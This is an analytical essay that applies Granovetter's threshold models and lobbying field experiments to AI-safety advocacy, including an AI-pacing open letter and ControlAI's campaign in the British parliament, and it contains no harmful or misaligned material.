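Knowing where others stand matters most when people are waiting for one another. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must join in before that person will. This differs from the food bank's threshold, which is the six volunteers it needs to open.

Imagine 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

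If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so there is only one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so anyone who judged their members' attitudes by what the crowds did would be badly wrong.

More generally, let F(x) be the share of people who will join once a share x of the group has joined. If a share r has joined so far, the share at the next step is F(r), and joining stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 people out of 100. By this rule, about one person joins if the standard deviation is 10, but almost everyone joins if it is 15, because the wider spread includes more people who are willing to join early.

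In the original crowd, if the person with threshold k refuses to join, only the k people before them will, so the crowd loses 100 − k participants.

| Threshold of the person who refuses | How many still join | Participants lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |

Early joiners matter far more here, though real groups may be less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes the result less sensitive to gaps of this kind. Suppose the person with threshold 1 refuses, but a passer-by who wasn't one of the 100 joins on impulse. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and the riot spreads to everyone except the person who refused. If the chance of a passer-by joining this way is 70%, the refusal reduces turnout by about 30 people on average instead of 99.

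A late joiner can also matter if many people are waiting for the same number of signatures. Suppose 300 employees will sign *Pacing the Frontier* once it has 1,400 names, and Ana thinks that without her and those 300, the total is equally likely to end at any number from 1,324 to 1,423. By her estimate, there is a 1% chance that it would stop at 1,399, in which case her signature would bring in all 300. Her signature therefore brings in three others on average, with a 99% chance of bringing in none.

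### What the 1,325th signature adds

50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners, describes an experiment in which sociologists took 400 petitions on Change.org and randomly gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 visible signatures. Petitions that started with more signatures went on to gain more, but the effect was modest. The starting numbers differed by at least 18, so the effect of one extra signature is presumably even smaller.

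About 86% of the 1,324 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had done so by the end of its first day. If early signatures set off a cascade of others, most of it happened while the letter was circulating privately. But the organisers may have asked a lot of people who already agreed, in which case the early signers caused few others to sign.

Ana's signature could also influence the government, but the number of signers is probably a poor guide to that influence. The Center for AI Safety reports that another letter, from the Future of Life Institute, had over 50,000 signers. An official who reads *Pacing the Frontier* is likely to care more about who signed it, since chief scientists and people who build the systems know things that most of those 50,000 people don't. One more engineer's name adds little, unless the engineer is well known or comes from a company with few signers.

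Even so, a tiny effect might justify a few minutes' work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the letter as a whole averts one microdoom, which is 8,000 lives in expectation. The average effect is then about six lives per signer. If the last signature has a thousandth of that effect, it saves 0.006 lives, or one life for every 165 such signatures. Whether signing is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on whether the letter does any good. It could do none, and it could do harm if it led to a badly designed scheme. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

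Signing can also be risky. Granovetter expects untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured ones, because it's dangerous to be one of a few strikers when your job is insecure. The Hill reported on an earlier letter in which 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the 2026 list from its first day, includes 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134, or 24%.

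An anonymous signature adds to the total but is less useful to a colleague who wants to know who else has signed. By the time Ana reads the letter, senior people at several companies have signed it and two companies have welcomed it, so she probably risks much less than the 13 did. That also makes her signature weaker evidence of how worried she is.

### Three people and the British parliament

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In late 2024 it began asking British parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It had no contacts in parliament, and staffers and MPs warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

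A post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author covers the campaign up to 5 May 2026. ControlAI had 9 to 15 full-time staff, about three of whom worked on the UK parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. After more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed, and nearly half of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 supporters at the end of July. In ControlAI's own report, Andrea (2026) does not state the budget but calls it small compared with the scale of the problem.

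lgonza's post calls this one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics. It openly declares a conflict of interest, because both authors belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. It compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns, three of which appear below. The last column is worked out from the post's figures and counts only members of the House of Commons, since the campaigns differ in which other politicians they include.

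| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | Staff working on parliament | MPs per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 3 | 12 |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on leaving the EU | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 17–35 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

By this measure ControlAI's record is respectable but not exceptional. The comparison is unfair to it in some ways, though. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. By contrast, few parliamentarians had thought about superintelligence before ControlAI briefed them.

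In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a pattern like Granovetter's. She delivered the briefings for ControlAI and found the first supporters the hardest to win, because signing looked riskier when nobody else had done it. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less work.

The published totals don't show continued acceleration, though. ControlAI had at least 110 supporters by the end of January 2026, or about eight a month, and gained at most 15 more in the next three months. Perhaps its staff had turned to other work, or most of the willing lawmakers had already signed.

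Members of the public can take part by emailing their representatives. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent over 10,000 emails, and according to lgonza's post, these alone won an estimated five to ten supporters. At that rate, Ana's email would have a 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of winning one. If an email takes two minutes, volunteers spent 33 to 67 hours per supporter. Staff spent about 60 hours per supporter on the briefings, assuming a 160-hour month. So an email may achieve about as much per minute as a professional's work, although it probably helps that professionals are there to follow it up.

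A warning that persuades people of a danger may also discourage them from acting. 50CAN describes an experiment on about 100,000 people on an environmental group's mailing list. Adding a paragraph about how climate change threatened their health or food made readers more concerned, but 13% and 15% fewer signed a petition. The researchers thought the threat had made people less generous with their time. The experiment didn't test warnings about extinction, but a campaign that relies on them has reason to check whether they have the same effect.

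### Who gets the credit?

Two debates in the House of Lords followed ControlAI's campaign. In March 2026, a group of MPs also proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza's post appeared.

The signatures are the easiest of these results to attribute to ControlAI, because without it there would have been no statement to sign. It is harder to say how many of the signers would have become concerned anyway. People who agree to a meeting may already be more interested than those who refuse. García Martínez herself mentions two outside influences, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. A debate or an amendment has even more possible causes, including every other group speaking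 to the same politicians.

If parliament eventually passed a law, ControlAI might be one of a hundred organisations that had asked for it. Friends of the Earth was in that position with the Big Ask, a campaign it launched and worked on with a coalition of more than 100 groups. Britain passed a climate law three and a half years after the launch. Shapley values could divide the credit, but calculating them would require estimates of what each combination of groups would have achieved, which nobody knows.

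A campaign could learn more about its effect by choosing at random whom to approach first. ControlAI couldn't brief all of the roughly 1,400 British parliamentarians at once, so it could have drawn lots for the order, then compared how those already briefed and those still waiting voted or what they said in debates. Comparing signatures would show little, since hardly anyone signs a statement they haven't seen. Deepfakes, news stories and rival campaigns would affect both groups, so any sizeable difference would probably be due to ControlAI. The comparison would miss some of the effect if briefed lawmakers persuaded colleagues who were still waiting.

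### Experiments on calling a legislator

Political scientists have done this with emails and phone calls. In 2009 Daniel Bergan published an experiment he ran with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. As 50CAN describes it, he randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's supporters emailed only one. His paper, *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, reports a significant effect on two pivotal votes. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, legislators in the emailed group received about three emails each, and support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among them.

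A second experiment concerned a Michigan bill that required schools to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm rang constituents, read them a description of the bill, and put those who agreed through to their legislator. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

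Legislators due to receive 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those due to receive 22. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls are enough. If so, a 23rd call would add almost nothing to the chance of support, even though the first 22 added an average of about half a percentage point each. Suppose the first call produces the whole effect, which the experiment didn't test, and Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody else will call. Her call then adds 1.2 percentage points on average.

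Each experiment covered only one bill, and neither bill was famous. Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that get more publicity and divide the parties. A shift of twelve percentage points among 148 legislators is about 18 votes, which would decide a close vote but not a lopsided one.

*Writing Your Representatives* tries to allow for this by using past votes in Congress to estimate how often a small shift would have changed the outcome. It calculates that changing one outcome takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, where each member represents far more people. The ranges are wide, from 6,200 to 130,000 messages in Michigan and from 810,000 to 17 million in Congress.

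A 1 in 2.2 million chance is similar to one vote's chance of deciding a presidential election from a competitive state. If a federal law on AI would avert ten microdooms, or 80,000 deaths in expectation, one message saves an expected 0.036 lives, or about one life per 28 messages. If the law would avert only a hundredth of a microdoom, it takes 27,500 messages to save an expected life. If the law would make things worse, each message does harm in expectation.

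Other research is less encouraging. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that email has made sending messages so easy that their number no longer shows how much people care. In its survey of state legislators, the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. This may be consistent with the experiments, since a few calls from real constituents may work where many identical emails don't.

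Professional persuasion may not work well either. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four field experiments in two state legislatures. Expert information from lobbyists did not affect legislators' positions, but the same information from a member of the legislature's staff did. Those lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, whereas ControlAI tries to build longer relationships.

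### Outspent and outnumbered

A small campaign group has powerful opponents. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025, though some worked for non-profits. NOTUS reports that a network of political groups friendly to the AI industry had $70 million in cash. A separate group has started a $100 million ad campaign promoting Trump's AI agenda and doesn't plan to name its donors, according to MediaPost. In Britain, lgonza's post counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, while the campaign group ControlAI had roughly one over about the same period.

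These figures show how hard it will be to win, not that one more campaigner is useless. If the other side is certain to win, its strength acts as a buffer against anything Ana does. If the decision is in doubt, a fourth person in ControlAI's parliamentary team might well matter more than a 3,571st lobbyist. Spending is also a poor guide to who wins. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a book on lobbying in Washington which found that neither lobbying budgets nor campaign donations predicted success, perhaps because the spending on each side cancelled out.

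Competition is a more serious difficulty. If Britain banned superintelligence and developers elsewhere carried on, the ban might change little except where the work took place. Axios compares the same problem among companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. The table gives invented payoffs for one of two rival companies, and higher numbers are better for that company.

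| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning a dangerous race is worth less | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company races because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A voluntary agreement changes none of these numbers, so each side has reason to break it. A penalty of 2 for racing would lower its payoffs to 2 and −1, and slowing down would then be better in both columns.

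In the bottom row, the company wants to slow down if its rival does, so it should slow down if it thinks the chance of that is more than 50%. Here a promise might be enough, as long as each side believes it, and common knowledge is much more useful. A letter that raised the company's estimate from 40% to 60% would change its decision, just as one more rioter can lead someone who was waiting to join in.

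It isn't clear which of these describes AI companies. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote in his comment on the letter that no one is willing to stop alone, but that would be true in either case. Schulman would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, which makes most sense in the second. The technical tools the letter requests would be useful in both. A company would have more reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if it could check that the rival had done so, and a government would need some way to detect racing in order to penalise it.

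Governments compete too, and no higher authority can fine them. Andrea hopes that a coalition of countries will enforce a ban on superintelligence through inspections and sanctions, as countries have done to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Those countries would have to accept costs such as lost trade and perhaps slower economic growth. A lawmaker who signs ControlAI's statement doesn't agree to any of these costs, so the 125 signatures are weak evidence of how many lawmakers would vote for such a ban.
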